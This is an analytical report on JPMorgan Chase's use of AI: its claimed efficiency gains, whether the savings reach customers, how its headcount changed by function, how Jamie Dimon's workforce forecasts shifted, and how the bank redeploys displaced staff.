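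Of the six, the slide links only coding efficiency to AI by name, and its gain is probably the one marked "more than 10%". The slide does not define efficiency. Writing code faster helps less if engineers then spend longer reviewing and repairing it, so the time from an idea to a working product would be a better measure.

The other four measures are:

- the unit cost of fraud, which is losses and direct expenses in cents per $100 of sales
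- the processing cost per account, which covers statements and payments
- the number of transactions screened per employee in the payments business
- the cost of each trade in ordinary shares

Apart from the 6% that Barnum confirmed, the improvements range from 4% to 29%. These are large gains for one year, but in the slide the bank credits them to its investments in general. Some unit costs also fall simply because the bank is growing. If a payments system costs about the same to run regardless of volume, each payment costs less as volume rises.

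The figures are still better evidence than users' own estimates of the hours they save, because they are based on recorded work set against recorded costs or staff. To show how much of the gain came from AI, the bank would have to compare teams that had a tool with similar teams that did not, and it published no such comparison alongside the figures. Barnum said that, given the bank's size, no single efficiency initiative was likely to be material to the firm as a whole.

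### Do customers get the savings?

In July 2026 Dimon argued that AI would not raise banks' profit margins, because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. If AI makes a payment cheaper to process, one bank can lower its price or offer a better service for the same price. Its rivals have the same technology and must match the offer or lose business. Eventually every bank has lower costs, but customers keep most of the savings.

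He had made much the same case to investors in February, when a slide stated that the benefits of AI "will ultimately accrue to our customers and clients". Share trading is a good precedent, because technology transformed the business and made trades much cheaper for customers. Dimon recalled that a trade used to take five days and cost 25 cents, and now takes seconds and costs less than a penny.

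But his argument works better for some products than others. In February, Mayo asked why AI would not drive banks' intermediary fees to zero. Dimon said that some services were completely commoditised, but that customers also paid for advice, trust and protection from fraud. In foreign exchange, he said, a bank that does not offer the best price at that split second loses the trade, so savings there should reach customers quickly. A household choosing a checking account, however, is unlikely to compare banks' processing costs. Dimon put the fixed cost of such an account at about $200 a year. If AI cut that to $150, the bank could keep the $50 until a competitor forced it to offer customers a better deal.

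The bank's results so far do not show competition reducing its margins. Over five years, its profit before tax and provisions for bad loans grew by 10% a year, while revenue grew by 9%. AI may have had little to do with this. More than half of the revenue growth since 2019 came from interest income outside the trading business, and that income depends heavily on interest rates and how much the bank lends.

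JPMorgan has also kept a wide lead over its competitors over a longer period. According to JPMorgan Chase's slides, its return on shareholders' tangible capital from 2016 to 2025 averaged about 9 percentage points above its estimated cost of that capital, compared with about 2 points for its large US rivals. All of these banks were buying new technology throughout those years. Competition may well have led them to pass many savings on to customers, but it did not bring JPMorgan's returns down to its rivals' level.

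JPMorgan can also profit from AI by using it to win customers. Its share of US retail deposits rose from 8.1% to 11.1% between 2015 and 2025, for many reasons besides technology. If better marketing models and faster service help it take more business from slower banks, its total profit grows even if its profit margin doesn't. This would fit with the bank's own reporting, in which revenue is the largest part of the benefits from AI.

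Dimon's argument is therefore plausible for the industry over the long run, but less convincing as a forecast for his own bank over the next few years. The bank has at least not promised shareholders a windfall, and in February it kept its long-term target for return on tangible capital at 17%, below the 20% it earned in 2025.

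## What has happened to jobs at the bank so far?

JPMorgan's headcount rose by more than 3% between the end of 2023, before it launched LLM Suite, and June 2026, although growth almost stopped in 2025. The mix of jobs has changed more than the total. The bank has been adding financial advisers and bankers while reducing its operations staff, who do back-office work such as processing accounts, payments and disputes.

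### Total headcount

JPMorgan Chase had 309,926 employees at the end of 2023, according to its annual results. It had 320,560 on 30 June 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator.

| Date | Employees | Change since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 309,926 | |
| 31 December 2024 | 317,233 | +7,307 |
| 30 June 2025 | 317,160 | −73 |
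| 30 September 2025 | 318,153 | +993 |
| 31 December 2025 | 318,512 | +359 |
| 31 March 2026 | 320,079 | +1,567 |
| 30 June 2026 | 320,560 | +481 |

Most of the growth came in 2024, when headcount rose 2.4%. In 2025 it rose only 0.4%, but the bank added more people in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

In the second quarter of 2026, revenue excluding large one-off gains was 15% higher than a year earlier, according to JPMorgan Chase's earnings release, while headcount was only 1% higher. This gap is weak evidence of AI's effect, because revenue from trading shares rose 86% in very active markets, and a trading desk can handle much more business in a good quarter without hiring many more traders.

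### Which jobs grew and which shrank

In its February 2026 slides, JPMorgan Chase broke down the change in headcount during 2025 by function.

| Function | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Revenue-producing staff and front-office support | +4% |
| Technology | +1% |
| Operations | −4% |
| Support | −2% |
| All employees | About 0% |

The front office is the part of a bank that deals with clients. Support usually means departments such as finance, legal and human resources.

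Some of the front-office growth came from three groups that the bank counts separately: wealth management advisers, private bank advisers for richer clients, and senior bankers who serve companies. Their combined number grew from about 13,500 to 14,300 in 2025, and was about 11,300 three years earlier.

Barnum told investors in February that the bank also planned to open more than 160 branches in 2026, according to JPMorgan Chase's transcript. Dimon said in July that about 50,000 people worked in its branches, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 JPMorgan Chase & Co Earnings Call* (2026), an unofficial transcript. The bank has just over 5,000 branches, which works out to about ten people in each, so the new ones might create about 1,600 jobs, before counting any closures.

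The slide gives only percentages, so the number of operations jobs lost in 2025 is unclear. Dimon said in July that 150,000 people worked in the bank's operating centres and call centres. A 4% fall in a group that size would be 6,000 jobs. But the bank's total headcount rose by 1,279 in 2025, so the number of other staff would have had to increase by more than 7,000, or about 4.4%. No function on the slide grew that fast, and support shrank. The slide's operations category must therefore be smaller than Dimon's 150,000, and the fall was probably well under 6,000 jobs.

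Operations headcount can fall 4% in a year without layoffs. If one in ten employees leaves during the year, the bank can achieve that fall by replacing six of every ten who go. Outsiders could not distinguish this attrition from the bank dismissing 4% of the staff and replacing everyone else who left.

### The consumer bank's five-year forecast

In May 2025 Marianne Lake told investors that she expected the consumer bank to grow its business by more than 25% over five years while its operations headcount fell by about 10%.

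A 10% fall in headcount over five years is about 2% a year, but output per employee would change much more. Suppose 1,000 employees handle 100,000 accounts, or 100 each. On Lake's forecast, 900 employees would handle 125,000 accounts five years later, or about 139 each. That is 39% more per employee, or nearly 7% more every year.

At the original rate of 100 accounts per employee, the bank would have needed 1,250 employees for the larger business. It would have 900, which is 350 fewer. Only 100 of those 350 jobs exist today, and the bank would have created the other 250 if its employees had not become more productive. A count of layoffs would not include those 250 jobs, but their absence matters to people looking for work in a call centre or a processing office.

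The consumer bank seems to be roughly on course to meet Lake's forecast. Its accounts per operations employee rose 6% in 2025, slightly less than the forecast requires. Checking accounts grew by about 4% that year, according to JPMorgan Chase's slides. If its other accounts grew at a similar rate, the division ended the year with about 2% fewer operations employees, which is the pace she forecast. This check is rough, because she may have measured the growth of the business by something other than accounts.

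The 4% fall on the February slide covers the whole bank, including people who process share trades and payments for large companies. Lake's forecast did not include them, and their numbers may have fallen faster than those in the consumer bank. The two figures therefore don't show that the bank is cutting operations jobs twice as fast as planned.

### Units that shrank by 30 to 40%

Dimon gave analysts much larger numbers on the bank's second-quarter results call on 14 July 2026. He said AI had reduced jobs by 30 to 40% in some parts of the bank, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. The article paraphrased his remark and did not identify those parts, or give their size or the period over which they shrank.

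The headline's word "divisions" is misleading, because Dimon must have meant smaller units. JPMorgan has three main business divisions, and losing 30% or more of the staff in any of them would almost certainly have reduced the bank's total headcount, which was rising.

AI has halved the manual checks done by the investment bank's transaction-screening teams, so those teams could easily have shrunk by a third. That is a guess, because Petno and Rohrbaugh, who reported the drop in checks, gave no staff numbers. Dimon may also have been thinking of different work.

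A large cut in one unit barely changes JPMorgan's total headcount. If a unit of 5,000 people shrank by 40%, it would lose 2,000 jobs, or 0.6% of the total. The bank added 3,400 people in the year to June 2026. It could have made such a cut during that year and still grown if it hired enough people elsewhere.

The number of people dismissed could be much lower than 2,000. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 resign or retire and the bank does not replace them, 900 move to other jobs at the bank, and 300 lose their jobs. The unit would be 2,000 people smaller, the bank's headcount would have fallen by 1,100, and 300 people would have been laid off. A headline could use any of these figures. Dimon said in July that most of the affected employees had been offered other jobs at the bank, according to The Next Web, but they may not all have accepted.

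The 900 people who move also fill jobs that might have gone to outsiders. JPMorgan would therefore employ 2,000 fewer people than if it had kept the unit at full size and filled those jobs from outside, even though it laid off only 300.

If 15% of a unit's staff leave each year and the bank replaces none of them, the unit shrinks by nearly 40% in three years without layoffs. A 40% cut in three months would almost certainly mean layoffs or a hurried search for other jobs. Without knowing the period, readers cannot tell from Dimon's figure which of these happened.

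The next day, Dimon said "the headcount won't go down." Even if he meant the whole bank, that is consistent with what he had told analysts, because some units can shrink a great deal while the total stays level or grows.

### How much is due to AI?

The headcount figures show how many people worked at the bank, or how much a function grew or shrank, but not what caused the changes, so it is very hard to tell how many jobs AI has removed.

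The main rival explanation is that the bank deliberately held back hiring in 2025. Barnum described the policy to investors as "living within our means", according to JPMorgan Chase's transcript. He said it was meant to discourage managers from hiring automatically whenever a problem or an opportunity came up, and was not "a crude hiring freeze". Growing revenue was still the priority. Such a policy would tend to produce the pattern on the slide, with more client-facing staff and fewer in operations and support, even at a bank that used no AI.

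Headcount growth slowed sharply in 2025, but the timing does not show whether AI was the cause, because 2025 was both the first full year in which employees had LLM Suite and the year of the hiring restraint. Barnum said in February that the bank was taking "a more flexible approach" for 2026 and had budgeted for extra technology staff. Total headcount then began to rise faster again, even as AI kept spreading through the bank. This suggests that hiring policy and the state of the business have affected total headcount more than AI has, although very busy markets in 2026 may have encouraged hiring too.

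AI could still be important within operations, but banks were automating this kind of work long before large language models. When a customer disputes a card payment in an app instead of by telephone, the bank needs less staff time whether or not the app uses AI. When Dimon says AI has made units smaller, he may also be counting the bank's older machine learning systems.

Dimon said the hours saved with LLM Suite had not shown up in headcount, which is some evidence that generative AI had little effect on it in 2025. But he was talking about general use by staff, and a tool built for one team's work could have a much larger effect on that team.

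Moving work to another place or company can also distort the figures. If JPMorgan closes a processing job in Ohio and opens the same job in its own office in India, its operations headcount stays the same, though someone in Ohio is out of work. If it gives the job to an outside contractor instead, its headcount falls because the count excludes contractors, even though the work may be no more productive than before. Neither the slides nor the total in the quarterly filing separates these moves from cuts to jobs that are no longer needed.

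AI can also affect hiring before it does any of the work. Crosman (2026) reported in July, in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI. A manager who expects an AI agent to take over part of a team's work next year may leave a post empty this year. If the agent turns out to do the work badly, the manager may have to hire again, and the fall in headcount will have been temporary.

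The bank could give a clearer picture by publishing the number of jobs lost in each unit, how many of those workers resigned, moved or were laid off, and where their work went. Even then, someone would have to estimate how many people each unit would have needed without AI. That is easiest for simple, repeated work such as checking payments, where the bank can compare how long each check takes before and after a new system is introduced.

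### JPMorgan and its large rivals

JPMorgan kept adding employees in 2025, while the six largest US banks as a group shrank. The six, which also include Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, ended the year with about 10,600 fewer employees than they had at the start. JPMorgan added 1,279, so the other five together must have lost nearly 12,000.

The figures for early 2026 are less clear. The Next Web wrote that Wall Street's largest banks had shed 15,000 jobs in a single quarter earlier in the year. JPMorgan added 1,567 people in the first quarter, so if the 15,000 is a net figure for all six banks in that quarter, the other five lost more than 16,500. But 金融界's *交易业务狂赚也挡不住“瘦身潮”!美国大型银行裁员速度创六年新高 AI成关键推手* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, says those five banks cut more than 10,000 jobs in the second quarter, and describes this as the group's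 largest quarterly fall since its data began in early 2020. The first-quarter loss would have been larger, so the two accounts can't both be right unless they count different things. The 15,000 may cover a longer period, such as the year to March.

JPMorgan added 481 people in the second quarter and was the only one of the six banks whose headcount grew.

JPMorgan ranks first in the Evident index, yet its headcount has risen while headcount at banks ranked below it has fallen. This makes it harder to explain the cuts across Wall Street mainly by AI. A bank's headcount seems to depend more on its growth plans and costs than on how much AI it has.

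The rivals have given other reasons for some of their cuts. 金融界 reported that Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, is trying to raise the bank's returns to shareholders. Citigroup made three rounds of cuts in New York in the first nine months of 2026, affecting 820 people, according to *Citi's 2026 layoffs have been more frequent and widespread than we thought* (Butcher, 2026). Butcher's sources described further cuts in Florida, Missouri and Kentucky, mostly among middle- and back-office employees, and named teams working on risk, compliance, regulatory reporting and fraud detection.

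Wells Fargo gives AI a larger role. Its chief financial officer, Michael Santomassimo, said in July that he expected the bank to operate with fewer people, and that technology, especially AI, was helping it get there faster or in different ways. McMurray's *Wells Fargo is "immensely bullish" on AI... kind of* reports that by the third quarter the bank's headcount was 8% lower than a year before. McMurray introduced that figure by saying that automation brings job cuts, but the uses of AI he described (writing code, fixing security flaws and making lending decisions faster) are unlikely to explain such a large fall in one year. Santomassimo's account, in which AI is helping a bank that already meant to shrink, is more plausible.

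The kinds of jobs at risk look similar from bank to bank. Barclays, a British bank, was removing 5,000 jobs in late 2026, 60% of them in support functions, according to Butcher's *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts*. JPMorgan has also been reducing support and operations jobs, but it has more than offset those reductions by hiring advisers, bankers and branch staff. It was one of only four banks in Butcher's survey that did not mention cutting costs in the fourth quarter.

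JPMorgan may also be growing partly by taking customers from slower rivals. If AI is helping it do this, it may need more advisers while those banks need fewer people of every kind. Its own headcount would then make AI's effect on jobs across banking look better than it is. There is no good evidence yet on the size of this effect, and JPMorgan was gaining market share for years before it had LLM Suite.

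## What has the bank told staff and investors to expect?

JPMorgan's executives have consistently said that AI will shrink some kinds of work, but their forecasts for the bank's total headcount have varied. Dimon predicted in November 2025 that it would hold steady or rise, guessed in January and May 2026 that it would fall, and said in July that it would not go down. He gave no figures for any of these forecasts. The most specific forecast is still Marianne Lake's from May 2025, that operations staff in the consumer bank would fall by about 10% over five years.

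### Steady or rising, then fewer

In October 2025 Dimon said that better procedures could lead to a drop in headcount, according to Fortune, though he found it hard to value two hours saved in a working day. Three weeks later he sounded more optimistic, telling CNN that headcount would probably hold steady or rise as the bank rolled out AI, if "we do a good job" (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan CEO Sees Headcount Steady Despite AI*, 2025). "We always redeploy," he said of people whose work AI affects. Other employers were cutting jobs at the time, so staff had reason to find this reassuring.

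If AI lets each employee do 20% more work, the bank needs 20% more work to keep the same number of people busy. The forecast depends heavily on the bank doing "a good job," which presumably means winning enough business to provide that work. In that case Dimon was forecasting the bank's growth as much as the effects of AI, and a recession could prove him wrong even if the technology did what he expected.

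In December, Dimon made predictions about jobs across the whole economy rather than at JPMorgan. According to Fox Business' *Jamie Dimon predicts AI will not 'dramatically reduce' jobs*, he did not think AI would "dramatically reduce" jobs in the next year. He thought it would probably create more jobs in total in the short run, partly because people are needed to build the infrastructure. He also said that it would eliminate jobs and that the change might come too fast for society.

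At Davos in January, Dimon guessed that JPMorgan would have fewer employees in five years. In February he told investors that the bank already had "huge redeployment plans" and would have to "up that a little bit", according to the bank's transcript. This suggests that he expected AI to displace more people.

### The April letters

Dimon and his chief operating officer, Jennifer Piepszak, both wrote to shareholders on 6 April 2026. In his *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* (2026), Dimon wrote that AI "will definitely eliminate some jobs, while it enhances others". Piepszak wrote that "the goal is not fewer headcount". The two might seem to disagree if these lines are read in isolation.

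Dimon's and Piepszak's statements are compatible. Dimon predicted that some jobs would go, without saying how many or whether new ones would outnumber them. Piepszak described what the bank is trying to achieve, and a bank can end up with fewer employees without aiming to. She conceded in the same sentence that fewer people "will likely be the outcome in certain jobs". She planned to put the capacity that AI frees up into growth.

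Dimon expected AI to affect almost every function in the company and to spread far faster than electricity or the internet did. He thought it would create many jobs, including some in cybersecurity and AI itself, and pointed to a shortage of workers for many well-paid jobs. But he warned that companies might deploy AI faster than workers could adapt, whereas earlier technologies had given people time to retrain. He wrote that the bank "will have definitive plans" to support and redeploy affected staff, though he had told investors in February that it already had such plans.

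The same letter contains a workforce forecast unrelated to AI. Over a decade, the bank's headcount fell from 30,000 to 24,000 in New York City and rose from 26,000 to 32,000 in Texas. Dimon blamed New York's high taxes and said the trend would probably continue, so some New York employees may lose their jobs to relocation before they lose them to AI.

He also called hiring bankers a good use of the bank's spare capital. The number of senior bankers in global banking had risen nearly 8% in 2025, from 3,872 to 4,171.

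### The Shanghai interview

Six weeks later, Dimon seemed to say something quite different about bankers when he said of AI, "I think it will reduce our jobs down the road." He was speaking to Bloomberg Television on 21 May at the bank's China Summit in Shanghai. He expected to hire "more AI people and fewer bankers in certain categories", and said AI would make those bankers more productive.

The Star's headline, *JPMorgan will hire more for AI and fewer bankers, says CEO* (2026), leaves out Dimon's qualifier "in certain categories", which makes the change sound much broader than he did. He did not name the categories in the remarks the press quoted. He could have meant, for example, that the bank would hire fewer junior bankers who prepare documents while still adding senior ones who bring in clients.

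The bank could also hire fewer bankers and still end up with more of them. Suppose it has 1,000 bankers of some kind, 100 leave each year and it usually hires 150. If it cuts hiring to 120, it still ends the year with 20 more bankers. The number falls only if hiring drops below 100. But students hoping to join the bank would have 30 fewer openings to compete for.

A subheading in the Miami Herald's *Jamie Dimon reveals AI impact on JPMorgan's hiring, headcount* said that the bank "plans to reduce headcount". This went further than Dimon, who had given an opinion about what AI would eventually do. The article itself explained that he was not announcing a wave of layoffs.

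He explained how the bank could shrink without large layoffs. About 10% of its staff, or 25,000 to 30,000 people, leave every year, and it could retrain or redeploy others or offer early retirement, according to the Wisconsin radio station WHBL. On those figures, leaving about one in nine of the vacated jobs unfilled would cut total headcount by 5% in five years. But people do not necessarily leave the units where AI has reduced the work.

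In an older Bloomberg interview, when the bank had $3.4 trillion in assets, Dimon put turnover at 20% a year and said he was "not worried" about AI changing jobs, according to Entrepreneur. His figure may have included people who moved between jobs inside the bank. If turnover really has halved, shrinking a unit by attrition alone would now take about twice as long.

That week, Bill Winters, the chief executive of Standard Chartered, had said that his bank was replacing "lower-value human capital" with technology as it cut thousands of support roles. Dimon called this "an inartful way to say something" but defended Winters as a friend, according to Retail Banker International. He was criticising the wording, and his own forecast was also that technology would replace jobs.

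JPMorgan was already hiring "AI people". *JPMorgan poaches Nomura's international AI strategy chief* (Herrera, 2026) reported in June that Tahir Zafar would join the bank in Singapore and work for Deep Thomas, who had come from Nomura the year before. Two senior appointments are little evidence of how many specialists the bank will employ. It would need thousands of them to offset even a small percentage fall in its other staff.

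### "Stop being breathless"

On 14 July Dimon told analysts that AI had already cut jobs by 30 to 40% in some parts of the bank. The next day, in conversation with Senator Dave McCormick at the Pennsylvania Defense and Innovation Summit, he said that AI had "created a lot of jobs in our company" and that in some areas "it's reduced jobs a little bit". Both statements can be true if the units that shrank were small, but the second doesn't convey how deep the cuts in those units were.

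He wanted people to "stop being breathless" and said "we don't really know" how AI will affect the workforce, according to Fox Business. He argued that technology had always created new jobs, and that planning would protect against losing old ones too fast "if, in fact, it ever happened".

He said "the headcount won't go down" because the bank would choose faster service over savings, which is possible in some kinds of work. If the same analysts can research twice as many companies, the bank may find clients for the extra research. In other work, customers don't want more of the product. They won't dispute more card payments because the bank settles disputes faster, so higher productivity there probably does mean fewer people.

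### Warnings about other risks

Some of Dimon's later warnings about AI were not about jobs. In August, *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) reported that he was trying to unite large companies around shared safeguards. His October warning about "rogue agents" concerned the security of customers' accounts.

### Which predictions changed

The forecasts contradict each other less than they appear to, because some cover particular functions, some the whole bank and some the economy. The bank has kept growing while some of its units shrank, and it could shrink while the economy adds jobs elsewhere.

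The bank's position on particular functions has hardly changed. Lake forecast in 2025 that operations staff would shrink, Piepszak expected fewer people in certain jobs, and Dimon accepted even in his most reassuring remarks that AI had reduced jobs in some areas.

Dimon's forecasts for the whole bank are harder to reconcile.

| Date | Setting | Total headcount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | CNN interview | Steady or higher, if the bank does "a good job" | As AI rolls out |
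| January 2026 | Davos interview | Lower | Five years |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg interview, Shanghai | Lower | "Down the road" |
| July 2026 | Pennsylvania summit | "Won't go down" | None given |

The January and May forecasts agree. The November forecast could fit with them if Dimon expected headcount to grow for a few years and then shrink. Headcount did keep rising through June 2026. The July remark fits less well, because if the bank would rather improve its service than save money now, it should still prefer that in five years. Either Dimon was talking about only some kinds of work, he changed his mind, or he was speaking loosely.

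It seems more likely that Dimon was speaking loosely. He called the January forecast a guess, began the May one with "I think", and said in July that nobody really knew. He probably does not have a settled view of how large the bank will be in 2031, and none of these remarks should count as the bank's official forecast.

Dimon's prediction for the economy has stayed much the same. He expects AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, and thinks it might do so too quickly. But his tone has changed. In July he complained that "we're kind of scaring the whole world" faster than was justified, though he himself had talked of a revolution in October 2025 and, at Davos, of civil unrest.

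### How much the audience explains

Dimon's remarks in July fit fairly well with the suspicion that he promises savings to investors and job security to everyone else. On the results call, an analyst asked when AI would slow the growth in the bank's expenses. "You don't uniquely benefit from AI," Dimon replied, according to The Next Web, adding that otherwise computers would already have raised the bank's margins to 80%. When pressed on whether the bank would become leaner, he acknowledged some job cuts. He played them down a day later at a public event with a senator.

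But the pattern doesn't hold over the whole year. Dimon made both of his forecasts of a smaller bank in media interviews, while Piepszak's statement about not aiming for fewer people appeared in a letter to shareholders. The question Dimon was answering probably mattered at least as much as the audience. At Davos, for instance, Minton Beddoes asked him directly whether the bank would have fewer employees in five years.

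In February, Bank of America analyst Ebrahim Poonawala raised the possibility that mass layoffs would lead people to default on their credit cards and car loans. Dimon agreed that AI could have such effects. Investors therefore have reason to ask about job cuts at other companies as well as at the bank, because a lender can save money by cutting its own staff and still lose money if layoffs elsewhere leave borrowers unable to repay.

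Dimon wrote that his annual letter is meant to be useful to employees as well as shareholders, and he hosted more than 60 town halls for staff in 2025. The bank's most consistent message to staff has been that it will retrain people and find them other jobs, but the strength of that message has varied. In November it was "we always redeploy", while in July Dimon said that most of those affected had been offered other jobs.

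Some rivals have told their staff more clearly what to expect. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, said in December 2025 that he expected the bank to have fewer employees in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Miami Herald. Standard Chartered gave a number of support roles and a four-year period. At JPMorgan, operations staff in the consumer bank have Lake's forecast, but junior bankers have only the phrases "certain categories" and "down the road" to go by.

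## What does the bank do for workers whose jobs AI takes?

JPMorgan offers another job at the bank to most of the employees it displaces, according to Dimon. It also runs AI courses, helps pay tuition and fills many vacancies internally. But Dimon has not said how many people AI has displaced or how many of them accepted another job, so it is hard to tell how well this works for them.

### What Dimon has said about redeployment

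In February, Dimon gave investors his fullest account of what the bank does for displaced workers, but it was only a few sentences long. According to JPMorgan Chase's transcript, he described the people AI had displaced as "usually well-trained and highly talented". Their skills give the bank a business reason to offer them other jobs. Moving an employee to another team saves the cost of recruiting someone new, and the employee already knows the bank's systems and rules.

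Dimon also said of the "huge redeployment plans" that "we spoke about it today". The heads of the main businesses had taken questions from investors shortly before he did, and none mentioned redeployment, so he may have meant the Operating Committee's private meeting that morning. A week later the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2026) described redeployment at the bank as "a strategic function". That may be right, but Dimon's remarks alone are weak evidence for it.

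On the July results call, an HSBC analyst pointed out that the payments company Block had cut 40% of its workforce, citing advances in AI, and asked whether banks could become leaner too. Dimon answered with his remark about cuts of 30 to 40%, which he said were in "discrete areas", according to Webull's unofficial transcript, *JPMorgan Chase Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026). His next words are garbled in the transcript, but The Next Web also took him to mean that most of the affected employees had been offered other jobs.

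"Most" is a weaker claim than he made in February, when he did not suggest that anyone had gone without an offer. Either some people had begun to leave without one by July, or his earlier statement was imprecise. Fox Business left out the qualification when it summarised his remarks of the following day, writing that the bank retrains and redeploys workers "rather than cutting headcount".

Dimon also told analysts in July that the bank was "preparing to make sure we can retrain our people", which sounds less advanced than the plans he had described in February. The two statements are consistent if the bank already had a way to find people other jobs but was still working out how to retrain those whose skills did not match the vacancies.

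### How redeployment works in a large firm

AI often takes over only part of a job, so workers keep their posts and do different tasks. Erdoes told investors, for example, that her division's document-checking tool removed "no-joy-work" so that employees could do something more valuable, according to JPMorgan Chase's transcript.

Redeployment usually starts when a manager decides that a team needs fewer people and picks the roles to cut. The firm tells the affected employees and gives them weeks or months to look for another job at the company. Human resources staff compare their skills with the vacancies, and some firms let employees apply before outsiders. The hiring manager then judges whether the candidate can do the job or could learn it in a reasonable time. The employee either moves, sometimes after training, or leaves, often with severance pay.

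Dimon has described only what the bank does after choosing which roles to cut, such as offering other jobs, retraining and early retirement. He did not explain how it chooses those roles, how long workers have to find another, whether they get priority over outside candidates, or whether the bank protects their pay. An offer could be for a similar job on the same floor or a worse-paid one in another state.

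Matching people to vacancies is difficult because the bank has been adding client-facing and technology staff while its operations and support functions shrink. In May, Dimon said AI was creating new jobs, especially in client-facing roles, Retail Banker International reported. Someone who settles card disputes might do well in a new branch, since they already know Chase's products and what customers complain about. Becoming a software engineer would take much longer, and a financial adviser in the United States usually needs a securities licence.

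Troy Rohrbaugh, who was taking over the consumer bank from Marianne Lake in July, according to Webull's transcript, will be responsible for much of this work. The consumer bank has 144,196 employees, more than any other part of the firm, including the operations staff in Lake's forecast.

### Why speed matters

The bank currently has many vacancies because 25,000 to 30,000 people leave each year, and it must hire about that many to stay the same size. That is several times the number of operations jobs it lost in 2025.

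Dimon said 150,000 people work in the bank's operating centres and call centres. If the bank came to need 20% fewer of them and spread the cut over five years, it would lose 30,000 jobs, or 6,000 a year. At a turnover of 10%, about 15,000 of these employees would leave in the first year anyway, so in principle the bank would not have to redeploy anyone. Faster cuts would put much more strain on redeployment.

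If the bank made the same cut in a single year, 15,000 people would still need new jobs after the usual departures. The rest of the bank has about 170,000 employees and, at the same turnover rate, would have about 17,000 vacancies. Nearly all of those vacancies, including those for engineers and bankers, would have to go to former operations and call-centre workers. Some could not do those jobs, so the bank would have to lay people off or keep paying them while they retrained.

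Actual turnover varies by team, and call centres tend to lose staff faster than most workplaces. Faster turnover would make a gradual cut even easier, but it would help less with a sudden one, because the remaining vacancies would still be for different kinds of work.

### Training and internal hiring

JPMorganChase offers all employees voluntary training in subjects including AI, data literacy, and operational and professional skills, according to its 10-K. Compulsory courses cover matters such as the bank's policies and standards. The bank also provides tuition assistance as part of a benefits package that varies by location. Piepszak, the chief operating officer, wrote in April 2026 that the bank would continue to "upskill, reskill and redeploy" employees as technology changed. In her letter a year earlier, she wrote that it had recently improved its education reimbursement.

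Neither the 10-K's section on employees nor Piepszak's letter includes the number of people who have taken an AI course, or what they did afterward. Even high enrollment would not necessarily mean that the training helps workers whose jobs AI takes. A course on using LLM Suite can help an analyst keep up with a changing job, but it will not prepare a payments processor to work as a branch banker. Because the training is voluntary, the workers most likely to lose their jobs may not sign up.

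Tuition assistance could support a bigger career change, but a part-time degree takes years, so an employee would have to start well before the bank cut their job.

According to JPMorganChase, Piepszak also wrote that the bank fills thousands of roles every year, "a large share through internal mobility opportunities", but she gave no percentage. Her examples were associate bankers who become market directors, and analysts and interns who go on to run large businesses. These are promotions that would happen even if the bank had never displaced anyone.

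Readers would therefore learn little about redeployment from the percentage alone. If a branch manager retires, the deputy may take the post, and a banker may take the deputy's. If the bank then hires an outsider to replace the banker, it has filled two of the three vacancies from inside without helping any displaced worker.

### Who misses out

The clearest gap in the bank's support is for contractors. The 10-K's information on training and benefits covers only the bank's own full-time and part-time employees. Dimon was also talking about the bank's own people when he described its redeployment plans, so his "most" presumably excludes contractors. If AI takes over a contractor's work, the bank can let the contract end.

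An operations worker in Manila or Mumbai cannot easily take a job in one of the 160 branches the bank is opening in the United States. The bank has 96,499 employees in Asia-Pacific, 30% of its workforce, and another 36,805 in Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. But some employees outside the US may have more protection than their American colleagues. Employers in Britain and Germany, for example, generally have to consider alternative jobs before making someone redundant.

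Some employees will turn down the job they are offered. Someone with children at school in New York, for example, might not want to move to Texas, where the bank has been adding staff. Dimon could still count that person among those who received an offer. If the bank recorded the departure as a resignation, the departure would also count toward the normal turnover that he expects to absorb most of the change.

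### Junior hiring

Redeployment doesn't help graduates who never get a job at the bank, though they bear much of the harm when a bank shrinks by not replacing workers who leave. The Miami Herald made this point about Dimon's May interview, describing the change as a reshaping of "who gets a job offer in the first place".

The bank has a reason to keep hiring juniors, since it would expect to promote today's analysts later. If AI does more of the research and drafting that juniors used to learn from, the bank will need another way to train them. Cutting their numbers would save money now but leave fewer experienced candidates for senior posts in ten years.

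The best test of whether Dimon's forecast of fewer bankers applies to these recruits would be how many analysts and interns the bank hires each year, and how many interns get permanent offers. A fall in 2026 would be unusually informative because a shortage of deals would not explain it. The Next Web reported that the bank's investment banking fees rose 30% in the second quarter from a year earlier. But the bank could still be hiring fewer juniors to control costs, or because it prefers experienced bankers.

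### Figures that would show how well redeployment works

PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026), which summarises another outlet's reporting, described workers across the banking industry as uneasy about their chief executives' remarks. Their unease does not show how JPMorgan treats people whose jobs disappear. An account from someone the bank had redeployed would be more useful, though one person's experience might not be typical.

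The following figures would answer more of this question. The bank does not give them in the 10-K's section on employees or in Piepszak's letter, and Dimon did not give them when he discussed redeployment with investors in February and July.

| Figure | What an outsider could learn from it |
|---|---|
| People displaced by AI each year, by unit | How large the problem is and whether it is growing |
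| How many received an offer | Whether "most" means 55% or 95% |
| How many accepted | Whether the offers were worth taking |
| Pay and location of the new job compared with the old | Whether people could keep their standard of living and stay where they were |
| How many still worked at the bank a year later | Whether the new jobs lasted |
| How many retrained, and for which jobs | Whether the training led to work |
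| Vacancies filled by displaced employees | How much of the internal hiring is redeployment and how much is promotion |

The bank could probably work out most of these figures from its payroll and hiring records, but the first depends on deciding which cuts AI caused.

The share of redeployed workers still at the bank after a year should be compared with the share for employees in general, which would be roughly 90% given turnover of about 10%. If only 60% of redeployed workers stayed, many of them had probably moved into jobs that did not suit them or that soon disappeared too.

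Without these figures, Dimon's statement that the bank offered most people other jobs could describe very different outcomes. If AI displaced 1,000 people, for example, the bank might offer jobs to 900, of whom 800 accept at similar pay and 700 still work there a year later. Or it might offer jobs to 550, of whom 250 accept, many for less pay, and 100 still work there a year later.

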